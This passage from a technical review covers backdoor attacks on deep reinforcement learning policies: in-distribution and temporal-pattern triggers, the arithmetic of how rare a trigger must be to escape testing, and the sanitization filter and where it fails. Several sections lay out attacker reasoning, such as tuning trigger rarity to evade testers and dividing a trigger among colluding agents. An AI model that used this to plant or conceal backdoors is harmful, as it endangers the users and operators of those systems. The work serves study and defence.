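The clean win rates come from games between two normal players, so they do not show how a clean policy fares against an opponent that stands still. The experiment therefore does not check Kiourti and colleagues' condition that the trigger should have little effect on a clean policy. The backdoor is the more likely cause of the drop, because a motionless opponent should be easy to beat in a race. However, a clean policy might also react badly to behaviour it had rarely seen in training.

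Longer triggers generally worked better, though a long pause is easier to notice. In the four-legged race, the victim won 40.9% of games when the opponent stood still for five steps and 5.0% when it stood still for 100. Backdooring the policy took far more poisoned data than Kiourti and colleagues had needed for Atari games. The victim still won 44.2% of triggered four-legged races with 10% of the data poisoned, and 26.0% with 40% poisoned.

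Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in three contests but did not restore the untriggered win rate in any of them. In the two-legged race, the victim won less often after fine-tuning than before, which Wang, Javed and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Another 500 rounds of training changed the win rates by at most about one percentage point.

They suspect that normal games reinforce the winning behaviour but do little to remove the losing behaviour, because opponents rarely show the trigger. If so, a rare trigger also makes a backdoor harder to remove by further training. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly. A direct test would vary how often opponents stand still in the games used for fine-tuning.

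### Ordinary events in an unusual order

Wang, Javed and colleagues used a sequence of moves as a trigger, but a motionless opponent is still easy to recognise in a short stretch of play. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead defines triggers by relations between successive observations. Each observation can be fairly ordinary even if the sequence almost never occurs, so the trigger can avoid accidental activation and still pass an inspection that looks at one observation at a time.

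They tested the idea on a policy that assigns cloud computing jobs to ten virtual machines and earns more reward for faster processing. The attacker is a customer who submits jobs of chosen sizes. Job sizes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 million instructions and a standard deviation of 20. One of the four triggers is a series of four jobs that meets these conditions, in millions of instructions:

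- The second job is between 2.6 and 3 smaller than the first.
- The third job is between 90 and 100 larger than the second.
- The fourth job is between 12 and 25 smaller than the third, and between 70 and 79 larger than the first.

Four successive jobs with sizes of 160, 157.2, 250 and 232 would meet all the conditions. None of these sizes is extremely rare on its own, since about six jobs in every 1,000 have a size of 250 or more. But if job sizes are independent, four successive jobs match the pattern by chance only about once in 70 million jobs.

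An ordinary test would almost certainly miss a pattern this rare, since each simulated episode contained only 1,000 jobs. But at 30 jobs per second, the highest rate in the main experiments, a scheduler in constant use would process 70 million jobs in 27 days. The backdoor would activate by accident about once a month, though only for a few steps each time. Yu and colleagues do not report how often their patterns occur naturally.

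During training, they inserted the pattern at random points and reversed the reward for the next three to seven steps, depending on the trigger. They did this by replacing a reward *r* between 0 and 1 with 1 − *r*. A short attack leaves more of the training data intact and lets the system return to normal quickly, which makes the disruption harder to trace.

Across the four triggers and five job rates, the attack success rate averaged about 98%. Without a trigger, the backdoored scheduler earned about 97% of the normal reward. A trigger containing an if-then rule was the hardest to learn, with a success rate of 91% at the lowest job rate, though larger networks made it easier to learn. Yu and colleagues limited their triggers to ten steps because LSTMs struggle to retain longer patterns, so an attacker can't make a sequence arbitrarily long to reduce the risk of accidental activation.

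Two practical problems remain. The four jobs must arrive one after another, which is hard to arrange if other customers are submitting jobs at the same time. Someone who compares successive jobs in the training data may also notice the pattern, because an increase of 90 to 100 from one job to the next should occur only about once in 1,900 jobs, and poisoning makes it more frequent.

*Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022) applied the same approach to driving. In its example, the attacker starts 30 to 60 metres ahead in the lane to the right. The attacker moves in front of the self-driving car while accelerating to 25 m/s, holds that speed for one step, then returns to the right-hand lane and slows to 20 m/s. After this manoeuvre, training rewards the self-driving car for closing in on the vehicle ahead and for crashing. Yu and Liu report a success rate above 98.5% and a change of at most 3.1%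 in normal performance.

The attacker's speed must be within 0.5 m/s of 20 m/s at the end of the manoeuvre. With limits this narrow, other drivers should rarely trigger the backdoor by accident, unless the network learns a looser pattern that includes similar manoeuvres.

### Traffic that almost matches the trigger

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of a driving data set and left the training to the victim. In one attack, the trigger was two cars passing the self-driving car at the same time, and the target behaviour was a sudden left turn. On the easiest roads, the poisoned policy reached its destination in every normal trip and in none of the triggered ones.

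A policy trained only on normal and triggered trips also turned left when a single car passed. Across two triggers and three difficulty levels, it failed to reach its destination in 78% to 100% of trips with traffic that resembled the trigger.

A test in normal traffic would not have revealed this problem. On the easiest roads, the backdoored policy earned an average reward of 372.64 in normal traffic, compared with 388.06 for a clean policy. In traffic that resembled the two-car trigger, its reward fell to 8.64. A small loss of reward in clean tests is therefore weak evidence against accidental activation unless the tests include situations similar to the trigger.

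Chen and colleagues reduced the problem with *negative training*, which adds examples to the training data in which traffic nearly matches the trigger and the self-driving car continues to drive correctly. This lowered the failure rate in such traffic to between 0% and 13%, without reducing reward in normal traffic. On the harder roads, a clean policy failed in about one trip in five, so the backdoor may not have caused the remaining failures.

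The result may not extend to all near misses. Chen and colleagues tested the policy with the same vehicle set-ups that had produced the counterexamples, so it had already trained on similar scenes. They used a formula to score how well each traffic scene matched the trigger, with positive scores for a match, and only scenes scoring −15 or lower became counterexamples. The policy's behaviour in scenes scoring between −15 and 0, which it is most likely to confuse with the trigger, remains untested.

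## 2021 to 2025: how rare a trigger has to be

The researchers who built triggers from traffic, opponents' moves and job sizes did not report how often those situations arise by chance. Ashcraft and Karra had formally defined such triggers in 2021, but their definition does not include probability either. In 2025, a larger study from the same laboratory described its triggers in enough detail to calculate how rare some are.

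### A definition without a probability

Ashcraft and Karra call a trigger in-distribution if it is a pattern in observations that the environment can produce, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Their example of an in-distribution trigger is a moment in Breakout when the ball's speed, direction and position all equal preset values.

Ashcraft and Karra tested the idea in a grid world where an agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A line of lava with one gap divides the grid, and the agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. They added a short second line of three lava squares. The trigger is a cross or "T" that appears when the short line touches the long one. Once the agent has seen this shape, training rewards it only for stepping into the lava squares that form the shape.

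After 40 million training frames (single observations), the agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger. In 94 of 100 episodes in which it saw the trigger shape, it walked into the shape. Ashcraft and Karra don't report results for a clean agent, so the three failures without the trigger could be ordinary mistakes or accidental activations of the backdoor.

The original task has only one line of lava and never produces a cross. Ashcraft and Karra call the cross in-distribution because their redesigned environment can produce it without any change to the rewards. The positions of both lines are settings in that environment, so whoever runs the program can make the cross common or rare, and it belongs to Ω in either case.

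In their last experiment, four agents in a game called Pursuit have to surround a fleeing one. The trigger occurs when the backdoored agent sees that it is one step away from completing the circle, and the target behaviour is to stop short. This trigger is in-distribution, but it would occur in many of the team's successful hunts, so a user would soon notice that the agent keeps failing to finish.

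Later work from the same research programme, TrojAI, made improbability an explicit aim. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the programme, which studied hidden backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes lava patterns that can occur naturally but are unlikely to.

### Why a rare trigger barely changes the return

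Suppose that a clean and a backdoored policy choose the same actions everywhere except in the trigger set *T*. Run both from the same starting state with the same random events. They behave identically until they reach *T*, so both have the same probability *p* of reaching it during an episode. Episodes that never reach *T* earn identical returns. Only a fraction *p* of episodes can differ, and none can differ by more than the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns, *G*<sub>max</sub> and *G*<sub>min</sub>:

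$$|J(\pi_{\text{clean}})-J(\pi_{\text{backdoored}})|\;\le\;p\,(G_{\max}-G_{\min})$$

Here *J* is the average return. For the warehouse robot, the best possible return is 6 and the worst is −100. The robot reaches the north-west corner in one episode out of 7,381, so the clean-return gap cannot exceed 106 ÷ 7,381, or about 0.014. The actual gap is only slightly smaller, because the backdoor lowers the return by nearly 106 in that episode.

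The bound applies to any target behaviour, however destructive, as long as the returns have a fixed range. Making the trigger ten times rarer makes the largest possible gap ten times smaller, so an attacker can hide the target behaviour from someone who looks only at average returns without making the behaviour milder.

### How many test episodes it takes

A tester can also look for individual episodes that go wrong. If the tester runs *N* independent episodes, the probability of reaching the trigger at least once is:

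$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For small *p*, this probability reaches 95% after about 3/*p* episodes. Someone testing the warehouse robot would need about 22,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it stuck in the corner. Comparing average returns instead would take nearly 100,000 episodes before the gap was twice its standard error, even if the tester knew the clean policy's average return exactly.

The attacker can use the same formula to decide how rare the trigger should be. For a 95% chance that the trigger stays hidden through *N* episodes, including those in normal use, *p* must be at most about 0.05/*N*. For 1,000 test episodes, the trigger should appear in at most about one episode in 20,000.

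These figures are for reaching the trigger, and a tester who reaches it may still not notice. A tester who runs 22,000 episodes of a task with a 1% failure rate will see about 220 ordinary failures, and one triggered failure would not stand out among them. Replaying each failed episode from the same starting conditions would help, because a reliable backdoor causes the failure every time, while a chance failure usually does not recur.

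Testing can also miss rare failures that are unrelated to backdoors. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard ways of testing reinforcement learning agents are very inefficient at finding rare, catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. It proposes deliberately searching for situations in which the agent fails. The formula above applies to a tester who only waits for the trigger to turn up.

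### Ten million wall patterns

*Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes a task, *Colorful Memory*, in which the probability of the trigger is easy to calculate. The agent starts in a room that contains either a key or a ball. It walks down a corridor to a junction with a key at one end and a ball at the other, and has to choose the object it saw in the room. It can't see the room and the junction at the same time, so the network needs a memory.

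In every episode, the program randomly assigns each wall square one of six colours. The *End Trigger* is a particular combination of colours on nine squares around the junction. The *Room Trigger* uses three squares beside the starting point, and some policies use both as a joint trigger. The agent always sees these squares during the task. When their colours match the trigger, the target behaviour is to choose the wrong object.

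With six equally likely colours, nine squares have 6<sup>9</sup> possible patterns and three squares have 6<sup>3</sup>. The table shows how many random episodes it takes to have a 5% and a 95% chance of encountering a particular pattern.

| Trigger | Possible patterns | Episodes for a 5% chance | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room Trigger, 3 squares | 216 | 11 | 646 |
| End Trigger, 9 squares | 10,077,696 | 517,000 | 30.2 million |
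| Both, 12 squares | 2,176,782,336 | 112 million | 6.5 billion |

A user who ran a few hundred episodes would probably meet the Room Trigger but almost certainly not the End Trigger. Finding the End Trigger by chance would take about 30 million episodes, or 600 million frames at 20 steps per episode. That is about as much simulation as training the policy, which took on the order of hundreds of millions of frames according to Ashcraft and colleagues.

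The End Trigger also shows that a trigger can be rare without looking unusual. In the 2019 grid world, the agent misbehaved in layouts unlike those it had trained on. In Colorful Memory, every wall pattern has the same one-in-ten-million probability, and the agent will probably never see the same pattern twice. A program that flags improbable observations would therefore have to flag every pattern or none.

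A human observer might still find some patterns odd. One example in the TrojAI report is an End Trigger in which all nine squares are grey. This combination is as unlikely as any other in Colorful Memory, but Ashcraft and colleagues developed that task from a standard version in which all the walls are grey. If a user moved the policy to the standard version, the trigger pattern would be present in every episode.

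The calculation applies only to random testing of the finished policy. Two of every ten training environments contained the trigger, so counting patterns in the training records would expose it, as with the warehouse corner.

### Results in four environments

Ashcraft and colleagues trained backdoored policies in three other environments.

- *LavaWorld* has one line of lava with a gap in it. The trigger changes every number in the observation, either by adding a constant between 20 and 200 or by multiplying by a constant between 10 and 24. The target behaviour is to walk into lava.
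- *Randomized LavaWorld* has ten lava squares in random positions on an 11-by-11 grid. The main trigger is a cross of five lava squares, and the target behaviour is to walk into one of them.
- *Modified Safety Gymnasium* is a physics simulation in which a three-wheeled robot drives to a green circle and avoids a red one, while blocks wander about at random. The trigger is two blocks that keep a fixed distance and fixed angles from the robot as it moves. The target behaviour is to drive to the red circle.

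LavaWorld's trigger is the only one of the four that someone has to add to the observation. Reese and colleagues give the normal range of the observation's numbers as 0 to 10, so adding 20 or more puts every number outside it. A simple range check would catch this trigger, but not the lava cross or the coloured walls.

The table shows the success rate of each kind of policy. Without the trigger, success means completing the user's task. With the trigger, it means showing the target behaviour, so a clean policy should score close to zero.

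| Environment | Clean, no trigger | Clean, with trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 98% | not reported | 98–99% | 98% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% | 23–25% | 100% | 93% |
| Colorful Memory | 100% | 2–5% | 100% | 100% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 99% | 3–4% | 98% | 98% |

The results for clean policies with the trigger present provide a comparison that the earlier experiments with motionless opponents lacked. In Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium, clean policies almost never showed the target behaviour, so the backdoor must cause it in the backdoored policies. LavaWorld lacks this comparison, and a clean policy might also walk into lava if someone scrambled its observations.

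The 23–25% in Randomized LavaWorld probably comes from the scoring method, because policies that never failed the ordinary task are unlikely to walk into lava that often. An agent can reach the goal without seeing the cross, and Ashcraft and colleagues count that as correct behaviour even if the cross was somewhere on the grid. If about a quarter of the triggered episodes were of this kind for backdoored policies too, their success rate when they did see the cross was about 91% instead of 93%.

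#### The policies that did not learn

These scores come from policies that Ashcraft and colleagues selected for good performance, except in Safety Gymnasium. In Randomized LavaWorld, they kept policies that scored at least 90% both with and without the trigger. In Colorful Memory, they kept only policies that scored 100%, which is why the table shows perfect scores there. They did not filter the 80 Safety Gymnasium policies this way, so those results are the most representative of the four.

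Ashcraft and colleagues also report how many training runs succeeded in a larger set of experiments, which included other triggers and network designs. They counted a policy as successful if it scored at least 95%.

| Environment | Clean policies that learned the user's task | Backdoored policies that learned the user's task | Backdoored policies that learned the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
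| LavaWorld | 92.2% of 450 | 93.1% of 450 | 53.8% of 450 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% of 496 | 83.9% of 741 | 13.4% of 741 |
| Colorful Memory | 50.0% of 180 | 86.1% of 360 | 67.2% of 360 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 100% of 240 | 100% of 240 | 99.6% of 240 |

In Randomized LavaWorld, only 99 of 741 attempts produced a backdoor that worked reliably. This low success rate makes more work for the attacker but offers the user little protection, since the attacker can train eight policies and hand over the best one. The TrojAI evaluation team also discarded many policies. Reese and colleagues list 144 Colorful Memory policies that were released and 396 that were not, because they either missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus.

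Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that the backdoor did not generally harm normal behaviour. This holds in three of the environments, but in Randomized LavaWorld about one in six backdoored policies failed to learn the user's task, while all 496 clean policies learned it. In Colorful Memory, backdoored policies learned the user's task more often than clean ones, perhaps because the backdoor required additional training.

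They also conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder for a network to learn. The results for the lava cross support this, but those for the wandering blocks do not, because almost every attempt in Safety Gymnasium succeeded. The four environments differ in task, network, training algorithm and kind of trigger, so the table does not show the effect of the trigger alone.

Memory may be part of the problem in Randomized LavaWorld. According to Reese and colleagues, the altered reward stays in force until the end of the episode after the agent sees the cross, but the networks in this environment have no memory. Once the agent turns away from the cross, it may receive an observation that also occurs in normal episodes, where the correct action is different. The network then produces the same output in both cases.

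#### A trigger that lasts for many steps

The wandering blocks are a borderline case of an in-distribution trigger. Two blocks can easily be on either side of the robot for a moment by chance, but they will hardly ever keep that formation while the robot drives across the scene. Ashcraft and colleagues accept that the whole sequence is almost certainly out-of-distribution, even though each observation is not.

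They suggest counting a sequence as in-distribution if its probability is greater than zero, but do not settle the case of zero probability. Their policies have no memory and see one observation at a time, so only the single observation matters. This also limits the damage from an accidental match. If the blocks line up for one step, the robot may take one wrong action, but it returns to normal as soon as the formation breaks.

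How rarely the trigger occurs by chance depends on how close the blocks have to be to the correct positions before the policy reacts. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that the blocks can take up a practically infinite number of positions, so an exhaustive search is unlikely to find the right one, but this does not make the trigger rare. For example, if the policy ignored distance and reacted whenever two blocks were within 10 degrees of the correct angles, two blocks moving at random would match in about one step in 160. Requiring the correct distances as well would make a match less likely.

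### Near misses

Both the bound and the episode count assume that the policy switches in exactly the states the attacker chose. Trained networks can also switch in other states. In 2019, Yang and colleagues had already seen an agent switch without being shown the patch. In Colorful Memory, Ashcraft and colleagues found that backdoored policies often chose the wrong object when the trigger was absent, particularly if the wall colours were similar to the trigger.

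They responded with a method like the negative training in Chen and colleagues' driving experiments. Their *close-to-trigger* environments copy the trigger pattern but change a few squares to other colours. Of the ten environments running in parallel, four were ordinary, four were close to the trigger and two contained the trigger itself. Reese and colleagues describe a similar precaution for image classifiers, which trained on correctly labelled pictures containing incorrect or non-working triggers.

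Ashcraft and colleagues report that this reduced the unwanted switching but give no figures for it. The number of similar patterns suggests how much is at stake. With nine squares and five wrong colours for each, the number of patterns that differ from the trigger in exactly *k* squares is:

$$\binom{9}{k}\,5^k$$

The table shows what would happen if a policy reacted to every pattern with up to the stated number of wrong squares.

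| Wrong squares tolerated | Patterns that activate the backdoor | Chance per episode | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 10,077,696 | 30.2 million |
| 1 | 46 | 1 in 219,080 | 656,000 |
| 2 | 946 | 1 in 10,653 | 31,900 |
| 3 | 11,446 | 1 in 880 | 2,640 |

If the policy tolerates three wrong squares, a trigger that should take 30 million episodes to find will probably turn up in fewer than 3,000. The Room Trigger has a smaller margin for error. If a policy tolerated one wrong square out of three, it would switch in about one episode in 14, and 39 episodes would give a 95% chance of seeing it switch.

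Real policies may not have such a clear boundary. According to *PolicyCleanse*, the four-legged robots from *BACKDOORL* were trained with 25-step triggers but reacted most strongly to 40-step ones.

The bound on the clean-return gap still holds if *T* stands for all the states in which the two policies differ, including those that only nearly match the trigger. The attacker knows which pattern the training rewarded but can only estimate this larger set by testing the policy. The number of possible wall patterns therefore sets an upper limit on how well the trigger is hidden.

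A backdoor that near misses can also trigger is easier for a tester to find, because it activates much more often. Errors that cluster in similar scenes are also a better clue than the same number of scattered errors. But a policy that makes no mistakes in 100 episodes could still have a true error rate as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. A backdoor that reacted to any pattern with up to three wrong squares would activate about once in 880 episodes, so it would probably not appear in a test of that length.

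### What the attacker has to arrange

An attacker can use a backdoor only if they can produce its trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues describe a trade-off between hiding the backdoor and being able to use it. Out-of-distribution triggers, such as the grey square in Atari games, are easy to hide but hard to produce once the policy is in use.

With an in-distribution trigger, the attacker still has to arrange the scene that activates it. A pattern made of many simple parts works well for this, much like a long password, because each additional wall square makes a chance match six times less likely but gives the attacker only one more square to paint. Going from nine squares to twelve makes the trigger 216 times rarer with only a third more squares to paint.

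The limit comes from errors in individual squares. Suppose that lighting, viewing angle or a painting error gives the policy the wrong colour for one square in ten. All nine squares of the End Trigger would then be correct in only 39% of attempts. If the policy also accepted patterns with one wrong square, the attack would work 77% of the time, but accidental activation would be 46 times as likely. The attacker has to choose between a strict trigger that often fails and a tolerant one that is easier to discover.

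A simulator draws a trigger such as a coloured square the same way every time. But Huang and colleagues found that fixed triggers often fail on a physical robot, so they trained policies with triggers that vary at random.

Moving triggers are even harder to set up. In the Safety Gymnasium experiments, the program kept the two blocks in the same position relative to the robot at every step. A real attacker would need two vehicles that could match the robot's turns and changes of speed, and the robot would behave normally again if either fell behind.

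Ashcraft and colleagues note that an attacker who only wants to cause damage, and does not care when, could rely on the trigger occurring naturally instead of producing it. Such an attacker would choose a trigger that is too rare to show up in the user's tests but common enough to appear in widespread use. If a trigger appears once in a million episodes, a user who runs 10,000 test episodes has about a 1% chance of encountering it. A fleet of robots that runs a million episodes a day would encounter it about once a day.

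## 2022 to 2026: removing the parts of an observation that a clean policy never produces

A user may need to run millions of test episodes before a rare trigger appears. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed a defence that does not require finding the trigger. The user filters every observation before it reaches the policy, keeping only the kinds of variation that occur in normal operation. If an attacker adds a small square to an unused part of the screen, the filter erases it and the backdoored policy plays as usual.

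Bharti and colleagues call this *sanitization* and designed it for someone who has downloaded a policy but lacks the resources to retrain it. The user only has to run the policy for a while in a place certain to be free of triggers, such as a closed test track for a self-driving car. The network's weights stay the same, and the user does not need to see them.

### How the filter works

An observation that consists of *D* numbers is a point in *D*-dimensional space. In normal operation, these points rarely spread out in every direction, because some of the numbers never change and others rise and fall together. The filter keeps the directions in which the points spread and discards the rest:

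1. Run the suspect policy for *n* episodes in the clean environment and take one state from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these states, which shows how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions, and their eigenvalues, which give the variance along each direction.
4. Keep the *d* directions with the largest eigenvalues. Together they form the *safe subspace* *E*, and the discarded directions form its complement, *E*<sup>⊥</sup>.
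5. Project each new observation onto the safe subspace and let the unchanged policy act on the result.

If *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>d</sub> are the directions kept, and the average observation is zero, the filtered policy is:

$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(s)=\tilde\pi\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_i u_i^{\top}s\Big)$$

When the average is not zero, the user subtracts it before projecting and adds it back afterwards.

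For a two-dimensional example, suppose the warehouse robot has two instruments that measure how far east of the middle of the floor it is. One counts wheel turns and the other is a ceiling camera. Four clean observations are (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Their average is zero and their covariance matrix is:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&2\\2&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalue is 4.5 in the direction (1, 1), where both readings change together, and 0.5 in the direction (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. If the user keeps only (1, 1), the projection replaces both readings with their average.

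Now an attacker adds 3 to the wheel reading and subtracts 3 from the camera reading, which turns (2, 1) into (5, −2). The average is still 1.5, so the policy still receives (1.5, 1.5) and cannot respond to the trigger. A trigger 100 times larger would also have no effect, because the two changes would still cancel.

One drawback of the filter is that the policy can no longer distinguish (2, 1) from (1, 2). The filter also fails completely against a trigger in the direction it keeps. If the attacker adds 4 to both readings, (2, 1) becomes (6, 5) and the policy receives (5.5, 5.5), which still contains the entire trigger.

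### The guarantee and its assumptions

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the filtered policy can lose while an attacker is presenting triggers. They make these assumptions:

- **Trigger:** The attacker adds the trigger to the observation, and it lies entirely in *E*<sup>⊥</sup>. The attacker can choose a new trigger at every step in response to everything that has happened so far, but the average size of the altered observation must stay below a constant *B*.
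- **Behaviour without the trigger:** The policy acts optimally in every state that belongs to normal operation, and can do anything elsewhere.
- **Smoothness:** Moving the observation by a distance *x* changes the action probabilities by at most *Lx* in total.
- **Normal states:** These stay within a fixed distance of zero in the discarded directions, and extreme values are very rare in every direction.

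Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If *V*\* is the best possible average discounted return and *V*<sub>filtered</sub> is the return of the filtered policy under attack, then:

$$V^{*}-V_{\text{filtered}}\;\le\;\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i}\;+\;\varepsilon$$

The first term comes from filtering ordinary observations. It depends on the discarded eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub>, and collecting more samples does not reduce it. It is zero if normal states do not vary in the discarded directions. The trigger *f* adds nothing to the loss because projection is linear and the projection of *f* is zero, so *s* + *f* and *s* have the same projection.

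The second term, ε, covers the error from estimating the safe subspace with a limited number of samples. Bharti and colleagues summarise the number of clean samples required as:

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The full theorem also requires more samples when the smallest eigenvalue kept is close to the largest one discarded, because their directions are then hard to tell apart.

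The bound is too loose to use for planning. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, but the first term multiplies *L* and the square root by 10,000, so it exceeds 100 whenever their product is above 0.01. For an observation with 28,224 numbers and an ε of 10, the formula for *n* gives 28 billion samples, ignoring constants, which is far more than the experiments needed. The theorem is more useful for explaining why the filter works when the trigger lies in *E*<sup>⊥</sup>.

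The theorem does not cover triggers that are rarely visited states. The warehouse robot occasionally reaches the north-west corner in normal operation, so the theorem assumes that the policy acts optimally there. A policy that misbehaves in that corner therefore does not meet Bharti and colleagues' definition of a backdoored policy.

In the paper's own toy example, the agent starts at a point where going right earns a single reward of 1, while going left earns 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step. The attacker shifts the observation upwards, in a direction that the clean environment never uses, and the policy goes right. With γ = 0.99, this reduces the return from 99 to 1. The attacker has to present the trigger for only one step, because the agent can't get back.

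### Results in Boxing and Breakout

Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two Atari games. In Boxing, the policy observes 32 numbers taken from the console's memory at four successive time steps. One byte is always zero in normal play, and the trigger sets it to 255. The backdoored policy then moves close to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back. In Breakout, the policy observes four successive images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The trigger is a 6-by-6-pixel square in the top left of the playing area, meant to make the policy stop moving the paddle.

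With enough clean samples, the filtered policies scored about as well under attack as the unfiltered ones did without the trigger. Bharti and colleagues tried up to 24 samples in Boxing and 36,864 in Breakout. Each result is an average over four trials of five episodes.

They kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10<sup>−10</sup>, which gave 24 directions in Boxing and about 20,000 in Breakout. Breakout needed so many samples because a covariance matrix computed from *n* samples has at most *n* eigenvalues above zero, so finding about 20,000 directions takes at least that many samples. With fewer samples, the filter also discards features that the policy needs to play.

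Choosing *d* is a separate problem, because the theory assumes that the user already knows it. In both games, performance fell when *d* was too small, because the filter lost useful features, and when *d* was too large, because the filter let the trigger through. To choose *d*, Bharti and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. This requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it only works if there is a clear drop.

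### A missing tile in Breakout

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas and colleagues tested the filter against a trigger that looks like part of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of coloured tiles, and each tile disappears when hit. The trigger was a single missing tile. They otherwise followed the method of Kiourti and colleagues' strong targeted attack to plant the backdoor, as Bharti and colleagues had.

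In one comparison, they increased the number of clean samples. In another, they held it at 32,768 and varied the number of directions kept, up to 28,000. The filter did not restore the policy's performance in either. Performance improved slightly above 25,000 directions, but there was no sign that this would continue. Few directions were left to add, and a filter that keeps all 28,224 returns every image unchanged.

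The same filter worked on the conspicuous square, which Vyas and colleagues describe as three by three pixels and Bharti and colleagues as six by six. With 20,000 directions, the filtered policy scored higher than the clean baseline. This makes it unlikely that the filter failed on the gap in the wall because the defence was reproduced incorrectly. A picture of the filtered screen also shows that the gap is still there.

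Simple arithmetic shows why a gap can survive. Let *W* be the image of the complete wall, and let *a* and *b* be the changes to the image when tiles A and B disappear. Suppose the clean samples include the complete wall, the wall without B, and the wall without both, but never the wall without A alone. That image is still a combination of the other three:

$$W+a \;=\; W+(W+a+b)-(W+b)$$

Any subspace that contains the three ordinary images also contains this one, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The filter therefore cannot detect that the combination is new, but the policy can still respond to it. Other parts of the image, such as the ball and the paddle, complicate the sum but do not change the principle.

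Vyas and colleagues also report that the filter took several days to run, longer than training the agent. Finding the eigenvectors takes a number of operations proportional to *D*<sup>3</sup>, where *D* is the size of the observation, and each projection takes a number proportional to *D*<sup>2</sup>, which is almost 800 million for Breakout. They then looked for triggers in the network's internal activity instead.

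#### Is the missing tile rare or unreachable?

Vyas and colleagues define in-distribution triggers as conditions that are exceedingly rare in the environment and that an attacker can deliberately create. They place the missing tile in this category because it looks plausible, but add that the game's mechanics make it "not practically possible". They do not explain which rule prevents it. Gaps are common in normal play, so something specific to this gap must prevent it, such as other tiles that the ball would have to remove first.

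If the game can never produce the image, the tile is an unreachable trigger and, like the square, would be out-of-distribution under Ashcraft and Karra's definition. The experiment therefore does not show that someone could carry out the attack by playing the game in an unusual way.

The filter should also fail on gaps that the game can produce, because it depends only on the directions in which an image differs from the average, not on how often the image occurs. A gap that sometimes appears in clean samples is even more certain to survive, because those samples add its direction to the safe subspace. Vyas and colleagues tested one trigger in one game, so the experiment does not show how many rare triggers survive the filter.

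### Rarity and direction are different things

For the warehouse robot with its trigger in the north-west corner, the column number has a variance of 1.25 in the states where the clean policy acts, and the row number, counted from the south, has a variance of 0.14. The two are uncorrelated. If the user keeps both directions, the filter changes nothing and the trigger still works.

A user who keeps only the east–west direction removes the trigger. The filter replaces every row number with the average, 1.12, so a robot in the corner appears to be on the bottom row and moves east. But the filter also hides when the robot has slid north and should move south. The robot reaches the dock only if it makes four moves without sliding, which happens in 66% of episodes. In the others, it pushes against the east wall until its 100 moves run out. The average return drops from 5 to about −30, whereas the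 backdoor lowered it by only about 0.01.

The row number reveals the trigger, but the robot also uses it to get home, and no choice of directions can separate the two uses. The coloured wall patterns in Colorful Memory pose the same problem, because each square takes on every colour in ordinary episodes and only the combination of colours is rare.

Some rare triggers do lie outside the safe subspace. Suppose a warning lamp lights up once in 100,000 episodes, in a part of the camera image that is otherwise always dark. The clean samples would probably not include the lit lamp, so the filter would erase its light and disable any backdoor that depended on it. The filter would also hide a real warning from the policy. If the lamp were lit in even one sample, a cut-off as low as 10<sup>−10</sup> would keep its direction in the safe subspace, and the trigger would work again.

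The filter can also remove some unreachable triggers and keep others. The cart position of −4.8 that Ma and colleagues used in CartPole never occurs in play, but the cart's position varies constantly, so the filter has to keep that direction. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Filter removes it | Filter keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare trigger** | A warning lamp in a part of the image that is otherwise dark | The north-west corner of the warehouse |
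| **Unreachable trigger** | The unused memory byte in Boxing | The cart position of −4.8 in CartPole |

*TooBadRL* (2025) reports a similar failure in four simulated control tasks, using triggers chosen by optimisation. Across the tasks, the filter lowered a score for the attack's overall effectiveness by only 1.1% (Pendulum) to 5.8% (BipedalWalker). The suggested explanation is that the triggers lie in directions that the filter keeps, since the policy needs those directions to perform well.

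In Pendulum, the filter may have nothing to discard. The observation consists of the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle and its speed of rotation, and all three vary in normal operation. An attacker could set the sine and cosine to zero at the same time, which no angle can produce, without leaving the safe subspace. Genuine observations lie on a curved surface, and a linear filter cannot detect whether a point is on that surface.

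### A trigger divided among several agents

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses the safe subspace to design an attack. Several agents train separately, share their policies and average them. The malicious agents divide the directions of *E*<sup>⊥</sup> among themselves, and each plants a response to its own part of the trigger. An honest agent that averages all the policies ends up with the complete backdoor. Each malicious agent's shared policy contains only a fragment, which Gao and colleagues argue is less destructive and harder to detect.

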